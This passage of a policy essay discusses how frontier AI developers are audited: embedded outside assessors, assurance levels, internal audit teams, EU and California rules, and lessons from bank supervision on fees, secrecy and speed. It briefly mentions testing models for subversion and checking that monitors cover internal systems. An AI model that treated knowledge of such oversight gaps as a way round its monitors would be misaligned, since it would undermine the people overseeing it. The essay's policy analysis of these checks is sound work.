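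Embedded assessors could make the committee more effective, since it depends on other people for its information. The committee will receive Transluce's full report without redactions, but none of the terms Transluce lists require OpenAI to wait for that report before releasing a model. OpenAI could release a model in January while the assessors were still writing up what they had seen in December. It could prevent this by requiring that, for any model an assessor has examined, the committee read the assessor's findings before deciding on release.

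### Proposals for stronger assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Readers could use the levels to judge how much an audit could have detected, which they can't judge from the word "independent".

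By this standard, the current pilots are nearer the bottom than the top. They last weeks or months, and the assessors rely heavily on records that the company selects, so a company could probably mislead them by leaving something out.

Brundage and colleagues compare AI with financial statements, food and consumer products, all of which get more rigorous outside scrutiny. Accountants give "reasonable assurance" that accounts are right after a full audit, but only "limited assurance" after a shorter review, meaning that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. If Apollo Research finds no subversion in its pilot, the result can probably support limited assurance at most. The retailer choosing a model for its refund agent should not take that result as proof that the model is safe.

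Malcolm Murray, of the non-profit SaferAI, has argued more generally that AI companies should borrow risk management from other fields instead of inventing it. Rules about people are the easiest to borrow. For example, US law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to hand over after five years, because long acquaintance makes criticism harder. An AI company could adopt that rule right away. Borrowed measurements are riskier, as the bank formulas for VaR and capital have shown.

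AI companies could also set up internal audit teams like those in banks. Internal auditors would have the same access as other employees and would not leave after six weeks. They would check that somebody had run the technical tests, that managers had closed open findings, and that monitors covered the intended systems.

Internal auditors should report to the board, so that an executive who wants a release cannot hide their findings. They would still work for the company, and at OpenAI the overlap between the two boards would make reporting to the board a weaker protection. Internal audit is therefore better as a complement to outside assessment than as a replacement for it. The auditors could tell outside assessors which records exist, which is hard to find out from outside the company.

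The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing its safety chapter commits developers to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to help train more evaluators.

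Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help customers more than it would constrain developers, because a developer could still hire any registered auditor it liked.

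### Scarce experts, fees, secrecy and speed

The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve with money. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. The OCC's 65 examiners at JPMorgan would have done that much work in their first three days. Apollo Research's pilot will take about two person-years. The industry also relies repeatedly on the same few organisations. METR has evaluated models for OpenAI, investigated its agents, tested its monitors and reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so a blind spot at METR would affect several of the industry's main outside checks.

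Some of the work needs only ordinary auditing skills, such as checking whether monitors cover every internal system or whether a manager approved an exception. The few assessors who understand reinforcement learning could then spend their time on the questions that require that knowledge.

Fees create a different problem, because a reviewer who needs the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing payment, but unpaid work depends on donors, and there may be too few of them to fund permanent teams at every large developer. The OCC shows that reviewed companies can fund the reviews if they can't use the money as leverage. Banks must pay the OCC's fees, and the agency chooses the examiners.

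Companies can regain leverage over their assessors if they are allowed to choose them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC's supervision to that of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for being more lenient. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. If AI developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the assessors, the assessors would not depend on donors and developers could not shop for a lenient reviewer. SB 813's competing certifiers would have needed close supervision to prevent that kind of shopping.

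Bank examinations are more secret than METR's report, since the public normally never learns a bank's rating, but that secrecy is tolerable because the examiners' agency can act on what they find. An assessor who can only publish loses most of their influence when the company removes the evidence. Developers sometimes need to keep the evidence confidential, and in those cases someone who has seen all of it should be able to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

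Faster AI progress makes each of these problems worse. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, an eleven-week assessment now covers as much progress as 21 weeks used to. METR published its results one week after leaving, much faster than most bank reviews, but it still raised its doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold almost four months after the date of the models in question. An early warning threshold is useful only if someone can tell that a model has crossed it in time to respond, which requires an assessor who is present when the results come in.
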